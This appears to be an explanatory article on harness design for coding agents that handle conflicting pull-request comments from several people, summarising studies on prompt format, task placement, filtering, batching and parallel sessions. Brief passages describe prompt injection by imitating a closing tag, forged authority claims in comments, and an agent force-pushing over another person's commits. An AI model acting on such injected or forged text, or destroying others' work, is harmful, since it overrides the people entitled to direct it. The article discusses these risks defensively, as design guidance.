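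The choice between tags and plain labels has made little consistent difference in tests. Yang and colleagues identified the sender of each message in natural language, with a name and a colon, or with XML tags, which mark where each message begins and ends. Models protected restricted information and served authorized users about equally well with all three formats. The researchers compared the formats in their access test but not in their instruction test.

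Eliav compared formats for a list of rules and found no model that reliably gained from markdown. One Qwen model followed 4.8 percentage points fewer of its 160 rules in markdown than in plain lines. With 40 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 18.1 points fewer in flowing prose than in plain lines, while the other four models changed by less than a point. Many of Gemini's failed answers lacked the requested essay and contained only a fragment of what looked like its private checking of the rules.

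Tags can also draw attention to the wrong thing. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a system that drafts answers for business tenders. When the developers rewrote its notes on each bid from prose into nested XML, the number of drafts that properly answered the question fell from 23 to 15 out of 31. More of the faulty drafts opened by describing what the requester wanted. The developers attribute this to the requester's tag, which came at the top of the notes and made the requester an obvious subject for the first sentence. On the pull request, the equivalent would be a changelog entry that begins "Ana requested". The sample is small and covers one kind of document, so the result isn't a reason to avoid tags, but it is a reason to read the agent's output after changing them.

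Once a team has chosen labels, it should keep their wording fixed. In Zhang and colleagues' test of many priority levels, changing only the format of the priority tags lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8 per cent. Models also behaved differently when the numbers in the tags changed but the order of priority stayed the same.

An experiment on models' internal states suggests one reason for this. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could read the source label of a text from the internal values of four open-weight models with at least 97.5 per cent accuracy. Controls, including one that kept the source and changed the words naming it, showed that the classifier had picked up the wording rather than a general representation of the source. The experiment doesn't establish that this information affects which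 tools a model calls.

Unlike a name and a colon, tags show where a long comment ends. But the harness has to neutralise any text in a comment that imitates a tag, or a stranger could write a closing tag followed by their own task.

### Is it enough to mark the task?

Laddha and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether task tags work without an explicit ban on following other people's requests. They gave each of several contradictory instructions a priority number and told the model that lower numbers take precedence. Marking one comment as the task and the rest as background is a two-level version of this scheme.

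The strongest result came from Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on. It obeyed the numbers in 98.5 per cent of replies that followed any of the instructions, but counting replies that followed none as failures lowered this to 87.1 per cent. The smallest models obeyed the numbers only about half the time. Reasoning helped most Qwen models and raised the largest from 75.7 to 95.4 per cent. Still, none of the 26 configurations kept even two levels in order in at least 95 per cent of usable replies.

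For a team using a strong reasoning model, a clear mark and a rule should therefore prevent most confusion about conflicting requests, but not all of it. In the test, each reply could satisfy only one instruction, whereas an agent on the pull request can update the changelog and then also write Ben's test. The test couldn't detect this error, which is the one that matters most under a trigger-only rule, and the mark might do nothing to prevent it. A sentence such as "Do only this task" seems worth including because it addresses the error directly and adds little text, although Willison's remark about long lists of prohibitions is a reason not to repeat it many times.

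A more thorough way to mark the task is to train the model on a format that separates instructions from reading material. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) proposes markup that gives every piece of text an identifier. An execution block names the instruction to run, the data to use and the place for the output. The goal of training is for the model to treat only the named instruction as a command, however the other text is phrased. In the example, the block would name c4 as the instruction and the other comments as data, so the model should read Ben's "add a test" without acting on it. A team can't get this behaviour by pasting the markup into an ordinary model's prompt, because the model has to learn what the markup means.

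### The task first, last or both

Several studies support putting the question after the material it depends on. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models scored over 14 percentage points higher when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after. Because models read left to right, as described earlier, a model given the options first reads them without having seen the passage, so it often relies on how plausible each one sounds.

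The best position for the question can depend on the model. *Ref-Long* (2025) reports that in preparatory runs for a test with long documents, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models did better with the question last and the larger one did better with it first. The test therefore used an order chosen separately for each model.

The distance between an instruction and the text it applies to can also affect accuracy. *MGAL* (2026) tested models on filling in missing sentences throughout a long document. Moving the instructions from the end to the beginning or middle made the models more accurate on gaps near the instructions and less accurate on distant ones. A task stated only once is likely to be far from some of the material it applies to.

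A prompt can state the task at both the start and the end, which avoids having to choose between them. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) compared prompts that described the task only before a long series of questions and answers with prompts that described it again just before the final question. Repeating the description greatly improved performance, which surprised the researchers because all the earlier answers were already examples of the right format.

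Repeating the task also guards against the order effects described earlier, in which models favour the first instruction within a message and often the later one across messages. When Laddha and colleagues moved a standing policy from the start of the conversation to after the competing instruction, Qwen 3 models followed it 20 to 48 percentage points more often, and gpt-oss models 12 to 20 points more often. Even then, only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations followed the policy in most conflicts. A team that doesn't know which effect will dominate in its model can put the task in both places, as the second prompt does.

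The end of the context is useful to an attacker for the same reason. If the prompt ended with the last comment in the discussion, anyone who could comment could put text there, so the harness should write the final lines itself.

Claude Code Action's May 2025 prompt ended with working instructions that referred to the trigger comment without repeating it. A harness could add a final line that repeats the request. During a long run, it could also insert that line again after every few tool results, because the results soon push the end of the prompt into the middle of the context.

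The evidence on order comes mostly from questions with one right answer. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a rule in a project's conventions file is different because it applies all the time rather than answering a query. "Update the changelog" is more like the questions in these studies than "do only this task" is. It is also unclear whether standing rules work better in the system prompt or the user's message. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

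### Muses-Bench's tests of authority lists and filtering

A list of who makes each decision should help when the task depends on something the users disagree about. If Ana's last comment had been "add the new timeout to the changelog", the agent would have to know whether the new timeout was 10 or 30, and the list would show that this was Ben's decision.

The harness should fill in this list, not the people commenting. Otherwise Ana could write "priority 1" in her comment. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect software to derive their priority tags from the source of each instruction. The list also needs a rule for ties, such as when two maintainers disagree. Zhang and colleagues give precedence to the later instruction.

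Yang and colleagues tested an authority list and two kinds of filtering on the Muses-Bench scenarios where users' instructions conflict. They compared each model's execution score on these scenarios with and without each method.

With the authority list, the model still saw everyone's requests, but it also received a verified record of each person's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts.

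In the isolation test, the model saw only one person's request. The researchers ran the test separately for each person who held the highest authority in a scenario and combined the results.

For perfect filtering, software kept only the requests from users with the highest authority and left them together in one prompt. Yang and colleagues call this an oracle because it uses the benchmark's answer to decide whose requests to keep, and a real harness wouldn't have that answer.

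The table shows the change in percentage points, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets.

| Model | One person alone | Authority list | Perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | +11.0 (5.8 to 16.2) | +7.3 (2.1 to 12.5) | −5.2 (−11.1 to 0.7) |
| GPT-4o mini | +5.8 (0.8 to 10.9) | −4.0 (−9.0 to 1.2) | +15.3 (10.7 to 19.9) |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.3 (−3.8 to 4.6) | +3.4 (−0.8 to 7.6) | Not tested |
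| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −7.1 (−11.6 to −2.6) | −5.8 (−9.7 to −1.8) | Not tested |

Four of the ten intervals include zero, so those changes could be due to chance. These are both of GPT-5.2's results, GPT-4o mini's result with the authority list, and Qwen3-30B's with perfect filtering. The other six are probably real effects. Two of them are declines by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one when it was given less context and the other when it was given more guidance.

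The authority list may be more useful on a pull request than this result suggests. Muses-Bench's ordinary prompt already ranks the users and includes a rule, so Yang and colleagues measured the effect of adding a fuller list to a short rule, not the effect of adding a rule where there was none. Where the harness supplies no rule, even one line stating that Ben decides about the client could make a larger difference. The result suggests keeping the list short, because the longer version didn't reliably help.

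Showing a model only one person's request helps separate the errors caused by other requests from those caused by harder work. With every request visible, GPT-4o mini scored 67.3 per cent when the requests were compatible and 49.7 when they conflicted, a gap of about 18 points. With one person's request visible, the gap fell to 5.5 points (61.0 against 55.5), so the other requests caused most of the difficulty for this model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was 17 points with every request visible and 21 with one (87.3 against 66.5). Removing the other requests didn't narrow the gap, which suggests that the work in the conflict scenarios was simply harder for it. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scenarios differ and the researchers scored them slightly differently. Still, filtering can fix only the errors that other people's requests cause, and a stronger model may make few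 of those.

When the requests were compatible, isolating one request didn't clearly help any of the four models. All four scored 2.0 to 6.3 points lower with one request than with all of them, but every interval for the difference included zero. None of the four is a current flagship, so a team would have to repeat the test on its own model.

### How filtering removes needed context

Yang and colleagues suggest that filtering makes it easier to choose between requests but can remove context the model needs to carry them out. For example, filtering out Ben's comments would remove the request that "@agent do what Ben asked as well" refers to. It would also remove context for "add the new timeout to the changelog", because the agent may need Ben's comment to learn that the timeout didn't change after all.

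This explanation doesn't fit all of their results. Isolation removes at least as much text as perfect filtering, yet Qwen3-30B gained 11.0 points from isolation and lost 5.2 from filtering. If missing context had caused the loss, isolation should have caused one too. The loss may be due to chance, or Qwen may have done worse because filtering could still leave text from several people in the prompt. Yang and colleagues didn't test which text a model needed.

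Leaving unrelated text in the context can also worsen a model's performance. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting material to 11 standard tests. On a test in which the model handles retail customers' requests with software tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.8 without distractions, 40.0 when the context also contained an unrelated chat from someone else, and 25.2 when the distraction resembled the task. This supports the earlier suggestion that old requests do more harm than test output. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and newer ones may be harder to distract.

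Changing the prompt didn't reliably solve the problem. In the tests with unrelated chats, it lowered the average scores of both models Lee and colleagues tried, from 34.8 to 32.6 for Qwen3-4B and from 23.0 to 16.7 for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Both models are small, so the result is weak evidence about flagship models, but it suggests that telling an agent to "ignore the other comments" protects it less than leaving them out.

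However, choosing what to leave out is difficult. Models answered questions about SocialMemBench's group chats at least as well when given the whole chat as when given only the parts that memory systems selected. Unlike the distractions in the previous tests, these chats contained the information needed to answer the questions. Most pull requests mix comments that explain the task with comments that have nothing to do with it.

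A reasonable compromise is for the harness to remove only the comments whose status makes this safe, and to give the agent a tool for fetching any that were left out. For the changelog request, the harness could drop Chloe's comment and Ana's replaced request but keep one line recording that Ben decided on 10 seconds. If the task refers to another comment, as "address this comment" does, the harness should include that comment and its thread. If the harness leaves out a comment the agent needs, the agent can fetch it, provided it notices that something is missing.

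### Starting a fresh context

Removing comments from a continuing session leaves behind the work the agent did in response to them. If the agent raised a timeout at Ana's request and then reversed the change at Ben's, the history still contains its reasoning about a 30-second timeout, the edited file and the test output. A fresh context contains none of this, so the agent reads the current value from the code.

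Claude Code Action starts afresh for each mention, but then puts the whole discussion back. In the strictest version, the prompt would contain only the task, the project's conventions and a short note:

```
Task c4, from Ana: update the changelog.
The pull request adds retries to the HTTP client.
Decided: the timeout stays at 10 (Ben, c2).
Already done: test for the retry path (c2).
```

This should make blending and stale instructions less likely, because 30 seconds doesn't appear anywhere and the note lists the test as finished. It also makes the agent rely heavily on the note. If the note leaves out the finished test and the task is broader than a changelog entry, the agent may write the test again. If a model wrote the note and misread Ben's comment, the agent in the next run won't have the discussion to check it against. Including the comment's identifier at least lets the agent look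 up the original.

Muses-Bench's isolation test is the closest measurement of this design. Isolation helped two of the four models and harmed one. The test doesn't measure the benefit of discarding old work, because each scenario lasted only one exchange.

### What software should hold outside the model

Every change so far depends on the model reading the context correctly. Ordinary software can store some facts and act on them without relying on the model to read them correctly.

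The simplest detail for the harness to handle is the reply address. When Ben's comment arrives, the harness creates a record for the run with the identifiers of his comment and its thread. The model gets a reply tool that accepts only text, and the harness uses the run's record to post that text in Ben's thread. Even if the model confuses Ben with Ana, or his request with the changelog request, its reply still goes to Ben's thread because the model never chooses the address. This would also prevent the wrong-thread replies that Cursor's users reported, as long as the harness keeps a separate record for each run.

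Claude Code Action came close to this in May 2025. According to the log in *Claude Code Actionのプロンプト設計が、AIエージェント開発にかなり参考になる件*, the harness created the reply comment and gave the model its ten-digit number, but the model had to copy that number into the tool call each time it updated the comment. The article also lists a tool for adding new comments, though the prompt told the model not to add any. Unless other settings blocked that tool, a confused model could still have replied somewhere else. A reply tool with no field for the number would have removed the risk.

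A batch needs slightly more because one run has to answer several people. The harness can ask for one report at a time, for example "report on c2", and post each answer in the matching thread. It can also refuse to finish until every request has a report, which catches some omissions. If the model describes the changelog when asked about the test, Ben gets the wrong report. He would notice that it didn't answer his question, whereas a "Done" meant for Ana could have misled him.

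The harness should also store each author's permissions and take them from GitHub's records rather than from the comments. If Ana writes that Ben is fine with 30 seconds, GitHub still has no record of Ben's approval. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports that researchers could sometimes get models to say that a claim of authority was invented or impossible to verify, but the experiments don't show that this doubt stops a model from acting. Software can block the action, for example by rejecting a commit that changes the client's settings file unless Ben requested or approved the change. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend checking authorization outside the model. Such checks work on files and accounts, so if the timeout is in the same file as the retry code, the harness can't easily allow one edit and block the other.

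The last thing to store is the status of each request. Zheng and colleagues' memory system offers a good pattern for this, although they built it to answer questions about chats. A model reads new messages and proposes to add a record, update one or do nothing. Ordinary code then checks the proposal and attaches a reference to the original message. An update keeps the older record and links a new one to it, so the system can retrieve either the current state or the whole history.

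For the four comments, a model would propose that Ben's "keep the timeout at 10" replaces Ana's request. The code would check that Ben is allowed to decide this, then link the two records. Ana's request would stay in the record, marked as replaced, so the agent could explain to her why the timeout is still 10. Only the code would be able to mark a request "done", and only after the commit existed and the tests had passed.

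With this division of work, a confused model can propose a wrong status but can't mark its own unfinished work as complete. The record can still be wrong. If the model misses that Ben's comment contains two requests, the harness will store only one, and the request for a test will be missing from every later prompt. If the agent's first reply listed the recorded requests, Ben could notice the omission before the work starts.

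## Should requests run together, in sequence or in separate sessions?

Once the harness has a list of open requests, it can give them to the agent as a batch in one prompt, one at a time in a single continuing session, or each in a fresh session. The fresh sessions can run one after another or in parallel.

| Arrangement | Confusion | Shared knowledge | Cost | Merge conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
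| One batch | Every request competes in one context | The agent reads the code once and can plan for all the requests | Low in principle, but not in the coding test below | None between requests |
| One session in sequence | Earlier requests stay in the context | The agent keeps its reasons for earlier edits | The harness resends a growing history | None between requests |
| Fresh session per request | Only one request in the context | Only what the code, commits and notes record | The agent rereads the code each time | None if each session starts from the last commit |
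| Parallel sessions | Only one request in each context | None while the sessions run | The same rereading, plus merging | Likely when requests touch the same code |

No study described here compares all four arrangements. The studies also don't include requests from more than one person, so they show how each arrangement affects the work but not how well an agent tells Ana's requests from Ben's.

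### One specification or successive requests

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a coding agent several requests in a batch with giving them in sequence. The researchers built each task from a series of real pull requests in one of six Python projects, treating each pull request as one request. Their main comparison has 15 tasks with 80 requests in total. The agent was OpenHands with five models, all now old.

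In the successive setting, the agent received one request at a time and kept its conversation and code. In the single-specification setting, it received all the descriptions in one document and planned before starting. In a third setting, each request ran alone on code written by the project's developers. If tests failed, the agent saw the errors and could try again. A request succeeded if its new tests passed and the existing ones still did.

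| Model | Alone on developers' code | Successive requests | One specification | Cost per task, successive / specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.25% | 43.75% | 45.00% | $21.46 / $47.08 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.25% | 48.75% | 37.50% | $12.33 / $17.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.75% | 43.75% | 38.75% | $17.47 / $27.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.25% | 31.25% | 27.50% | $5.41 / $10.70 |
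| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.75% | 32.50% | 37.50% | $4.75 / $7.56 |

The agent did better with successive requests for three of the five models. Over all five, it completed 160 of 400 requests in sequence and 149 from the single specification, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The single specification cost more with every model, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the sequence. This is surprising because a single specification lets the agent read shared code only once. The planning step and repeated attempts at a large task may have outweighed that saving.

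Agents handled requests best when each was run alone. A team can't reproduce that setting on a real pull request, because even a fresh session for Ana's changelog starts from the changes the agent has just made for Ben.

The study also provides the most direct evidence so far that coding agents act on stale instructions. Shastry and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures in the successive setting. It put 20 (44.4 per cent) in a category called "Solving Previous Issues" and 9 in the next largest category, incorrect implementation.

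In one case, the third request in a task was to fix a bug in the pandas function json_normalize. The agent saw leftover test output from the first request, which concerned the NamedAgg feature, and treated that as the current request. It rewrote NamedAgg and never fixed the bug.

The 44.4 per cent is a rough figure, because one model assigned all these labels and the failures come from a single older model. The pandas case suggests that, as a precaution, teams that keep one session open could clear old test output as well as mark the current request.

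### Twenty requests in fresh sessions

A fresh session removes old requests from the context but leaves the code they produced. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this on 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the result, but the agent was never told whether it had passed, and the next request followed either way.

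A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all its hidden tests. The ten models completed 51 per cent of chains on average over eight attempts. The last two columns below show results for single attempts, first without and then with a message that tells the agent when its work has failed.

| Model | Chains completed, eight attempts | One attempt, no message | One attempt, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
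| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 66.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 60.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 51.1% | 53.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 51.8% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 68.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 51.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 45.7% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 45.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 38.2% | 44.6% |

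Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51 per cent with a 95 per cent success rate on single requests. This doesn't by itself show that chaining does harm, because 20 independent requests with that success rate would all succeed only 36 per cent of the time. The chains did better than this partly because an agent could repair an earlier mistake before the end.

Better evidence of harm comes from giving a model the same request on two versions of the code. One contained a mistake the model had missed in the previous request, and the other was the developers' own code from the same point. Kimi K3 failed 25.0 per cent of the time on the faulty version and 5.6 per cent on the developers' version. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5 and 13.5 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 failed 21.8 and 13.1 per cent of the time, a difference that chance could explain.

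Who wrote the code mattered much less. When all the earlier requests had passed their tests, models did about as well on their own code as on the developers', with an average difference of 1 percentage point.

Confusion between requests can't explain the failures in the main runs, because each context contained only one request. A common cause was forgetting. In 44 per cent of the chains' first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before, and in 85 per cent of those cases the broken test belonged to an earlier request in the chain. For example, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (wrappers that alter how a function behaves) that it had added for an earlier request. It saw in the project's history that they were new, concluded that there was no older behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them, which made the earlier request's tests fail.

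On the example pull request, a later session could undo Ben's decision about the timeout in the same way. If a commit message or a test recorded the decision, that session could find it.

### An outside "that's wrong" and a fresh start

In the runs shown in the last column of the table, when a request left any of the chain's tests failing, the harness opened a fresh session with the same request and a note that external verification had failed. The note contained no diagnosis. The agent then had one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average completion rose from 51 to 59 per cent. The gain ranged from 1.1 to 22.1 points across the ten models, and for seven of them it was larger than chance would easily explain.

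The repair sessions also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point. This happened because the agent had to change code with no record in its context of having written it.

Starting a new conversation without the message didn't help. Cuadron and Gupta took runs that had used one conversation throughout and gave the next request after a missed mistake either in that conversation or in a new one, with the same faulty code in both. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 failed about equally often either way, while Fable 5 failed 4.1 points more often in the new conversation. A new conversation removes misleading text, as the previous section explained, but the mistakes here were in the code.

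A continuing conversation may also make repairs easier. When the message named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46 per cent of its mistakes in the original conversation and 28 per cent in a fresh one. Kimi K3 repaired 47 per cent and 33 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of mistakes differ, but it's a reason to keep Ben's session available until he has looked at the test.

The tests in this benchmark were hidden from the agent and covered each request closely, which a team's own tests may not do. Review by a second agent is a poor substitute for thorough tests. When the ten models reviewed finished work, seven accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones.

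### Running work in parallel

Running independent requests in parallel sessions can save time. Three requests that take 6, 10 and 2 minutes would take 18 minutes in sequence, but 10 minutes in parallel plus the time to merge the changes.

The closest test of this comes from agents that split one task among helpers, called sub-agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied fragile tasks) tested Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks. Each agent did every task once with parallel sub-agents available and once without.

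Parallel work used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, depending on the agent, and took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. It helped most on LoopsBench, a set of very large tasks, where Claude Code's success rate rose from 7.1 to 21.4 per cent and Codex's from 21.4 to 25.0. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are single bug reports, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83 to 59 per cent and Kimi Code's from 77 to 59, while Codex's stayed at 71.

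Requests such as Ben's are closer in size to the bug reports. But the drop on SWE-bench was measured with agents splitting one small job, so it doesn't show that parallel sessions would do as badly if each handled a whole request.

The researchers read all 1,062 parallel runs and found 804 coordination problems in 650 of them.

| Kind of problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 33.2% | A sub-agent replaced a source file that the main agent had already written and built |
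| Managing work in progress | 29.0% | The main agent allowed its sub-agents two hours when the whole task had a limit of 40 minutes |
| Dividing the work | 28.5% | Seventeen sub-agents studied a program, but none had the job of writing its replacement |
| Passing on information | 9.3% | One sub-agent's function returned a number where another's test expected text |

Agents writing to the same or related files at the same time accounted for 26.5 per cent of the problems. Temporary files can also collide. In one run, two sub-agents each deleted and rebuilt the folder /tmp/t1 for their own tests, so one unknowingly continued with the other's data.

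Parallel runs on GitHub usually have separate machines, which prevents collisions in temporary folders. But they lack a main agent that could notice when two pieces of work don't fit together. If one session changes how the client reports a failed retry while another writes Ben's test for the old behaviour, each session's tests can pass until the team combines the changes.

Parallel work did help in some runs. On one task, eight of Kimi Code's sub-agents prepared supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the core algorithm, which cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds. Li and colleagues also found that it helped when sub-agents tried alternative solutions or checked the main agent's assumptions. For a pull request, this suggests reserving parallel sessions for requests that touch clearly separate code, and giving each session its own branch.

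### Two runs on one branch

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, partly protects against overwriting. If Ben's run pushes a commit while Ana's is still working, Git rejects Ana's push because her run's copy lacks Ben's commit. Ana's agent then has to fetch Ben's commit and combine it with its own work.

Work can still be lost. The agent might force the push, which removes Ben's commit from the branch's history. If both runs changed the same lines, the agent has to resolve a conflict and may keep only its own version. It may also rewrite a whole file from the copy it read ten minutes earlier, deleting Ben's additions without a warning from Git. Two changes can also merge cleanly and still leave the wrong timeout, as in the earlier timing example.

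GitHub Actions, the service that runs these jobs, can keep them from overlapping. A workflow file can place runs in a named concurrency group, such as one per pull request, and GitHub then lets only one run in the group proceed at a time. Its long-standing default lets only one more run wait. If another arrives, GitHub cancels the waiting run and puts the new one in its place. With the `cancel-in-progress` option, GitHub also cancels the run already in progress when a new one arrives.

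These rules suit automatic tests, where only the newest version of the code matters, but they suit mentions badly. If Ana's 10:02 run is still going when she posts her changelog comment at 10:09, the run for that comment replaces Ben's waiting run. Ben's test is then left out, but the model didn't cause the omission. If the group covers the whole workflow, Chloe's 10:07 comment can have the same effect, because GitHub creates a run for it before the job checks for a mention.

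With cancel-in-progress on, Ben's mention would stop Ana's timeout change, which happens to be convenient, but her changelog request would then stop his test halfway. A team that wants every mention handled needs a queue that keeps them all. The team can check whether its concurrency settings allow this, or store the requests in the harness and have GitHub run one job that works through them.

### Grouping requests by fragility

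A batch needn't contain everything. Li and colleagues, whose study of composed tasks found that some lose accuracy when they share a prompt, also developed a way to group only those that tolerate it. They measured how each task's accuracy changed in groups of 3, 6, 10 and 20. For each task i, they then chose the group size k, including 1 for a task on its own, that maximizes

Δᵢ(k) + λ(1 − cₖ)

Here Δᵢ(k) is the expected change in accuracy, which is negative when grouping hurts. cₖ is the number of tokens a task uses in a group of k, as a share of what it uses alone, and λ sets how much accuracy a given token saving is worth. The researchers tuned λ on separate questions to keep the average accuracy loss within about half a percentage point. A simple program then packed the tasks into as few groups as possible without putting any task in a group larger than the size chosen for it.

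In an invented example, λ is 0.1 and running three tasks together halves the cost of each. The changelog entry loses no accuracy in the group, so it scores 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 there and 0 alone, and the method groups it. Ben's test loses 10 points of accuracy in the group, so it scores −0.10 + 0.05 = −0.05 there and 0 alone, and the method runs it alone.

On average, this used 43 per cent fewer tokens than running every task alone, with no loss of accuracy. The average excludes AIME, a competition mathematics dataset, where the method ran nearly every task alone. The saving was 68 to 74 per cent on the two easiest datasets and about 32 per cent on the other five. For Claude Opus 5, which the researchers tested only on graduate-level science questions, the saving was 24 per cent.

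These savings depend on having already run each task many times, which makes no sense for a one-off request. The researchers therefore trained a simple predictor to estimate a task's fragility from its text. On tasks it hadn't seen, it saved 31 per cent of tokens on average with little loss of accuracy. For Opus 5, however, it saved almost no tokens and lowered accuracy by 2 points.

The tasks were independent questions with no code to read, so we can't use the 43 per cent to predict how coding agents will perform. The rule behind it is still a sensible guess for them: changelog entries, spelling fixes and renamed variables can share a session, while anything that takes long reasoning gets its own. Li and colleagues likewise suggest handing difficult steps to sub-agents with a fresh context, though they didn't test this.

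### An ordering procedure

The table below applies a seven-step procedure to the four comments, on the assumption that every mention counts, the maintainer decides about the client, and no earlier run has handled anything.

| Step | Result at 10:09 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split comments into requests | Ana: timeout 30, changelog. Ben: timeout 10, retry test. Chloe: none | Judgement |
| 2. Drop finished and withdrawn requests | None to drop: the code has no retry test, and nobody has taken a request back | Judgement |
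| 3. Find contradictions | Timeout 30 against timeout 10 | Judgement |
| 4. Apply the stated rule, or ask | Ben decides, so his request replaces Ana's | Rule tested on office tasks; asking is judgement |
| 5. Order by dependency | Confirm the timeout, write the test, update the changelog | Judgement |
| 6. Test and commit each request | One commit for the test, one for the changelog, none for the timeout | Outside checks tested on coding agents; separate commits are judgement |
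| 7. Reply to each source | Separate replies to Ben's comment and to both of Ana's | Judgement |

None of these studies tests the procedure as a whole.

In step 1, the model should give a verdict on every comment, including "none" for Chloe's. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this is more reliable than asking only for a list of requests.

Step 2 should check the code as well as the record of past runs, because the record may be wrong. It should drop a request only if the work is already done, the person who made it has withdrawn it, or an earlier decision has replaced it. If Ana had written "never mind, 10 is fine", her first request would be dropped at this step. Ben's objection is a disagreement between two people, so it belongs in the next two steps.

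Four requests make six pairs to compare in step 3, and only one pair conflicts. A conflict is easy to spot when two requests give different values for the same setting. It is harder to spot when one request asks for five retries and another asks for the client to give up within 20 seconds, because someone has to work out that five retries at 10 seconds each could take 50 seconds. A model may miss this conflict, and it may only show up in a test.

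If the team had no rule for step 4, the harness should post one question that names both Ana and Ben, because models rarely raise such conflicts themselves. The agent could still write the retry test while waiting for an answer, as long as the test sets its own short timeout. The changelog entry should wait, since it may have to mention the new value.

The changelog also comes last in step 5 because it describes the other changes. Longer lists can have less obvious dependencies. In BOBA's chains, 73 per cent of requests after the first used a function, class or module that an earlier request had introduced, but only 29 per cent used one introduced by the request immediately before. Cuadron and Gupta didn't try other orders, but their finding that mistakes spread is a reason to start with the request that most others depend on and to have someone check the result before the rest begin.

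This is also when to choose an arrangement. Ben's test is the only hard request here, so it gets its own session. An agent can write the changelog entry afterwards in a fresh session, because the commits contain everything it needs. If Ben had asked for a second test that reused the first one's fake server, continuing his session would make more sense than having a new agent work out how that server behaves.

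Step 6 has the strongest support, but only when the check doesn't rely on the agent's own tests. The agents in BOBA ran tests before 97 per cent of their submissions. When those tests passed, the submission still failed the request's hidden tests 8.3 per cent of the time, close to the 8.6 per cent rate for all submissions. The harness should also run the project's full test suite after every request, because in 38.5 per cent of the chains' first failures, the new request's tests all passed and only older behaviour broke.

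Committing good tests along with the code helps. When the developers' tests for earlier requests were visible in the repository, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 had success rates 4 to 5 points higher on the next request. Part of this gain came from names and conventions that the tests revealed. Separate commits let the team undo the changelog entry without losing Ben's test.

A test can pass without testing anything, so it needs its own check. The harness could temporarily disable the retry code and confirm that Ben's new test then fails. This would catch the faulty retry test from the opening section.

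If Ben finds a problem, he should describe what he saw. In fresh repair sessions, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5 per cent of its mistakes when the message named the failing tests and 16.8 per cent when the message only reported a failure. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 37.1 per cent and 12.6 per cent, respectively.

In step 7, the harness posts each reply under the comment it has on record. Ben learns that the timeout is still 10 and which commit contains his test. Ana gets a link to the changelog commit under her 10:09 comment. The reply to her 10:02 comment is the easiest to forget because that comment has no matching commit, but without a reply she may ask for 30 seconds again.
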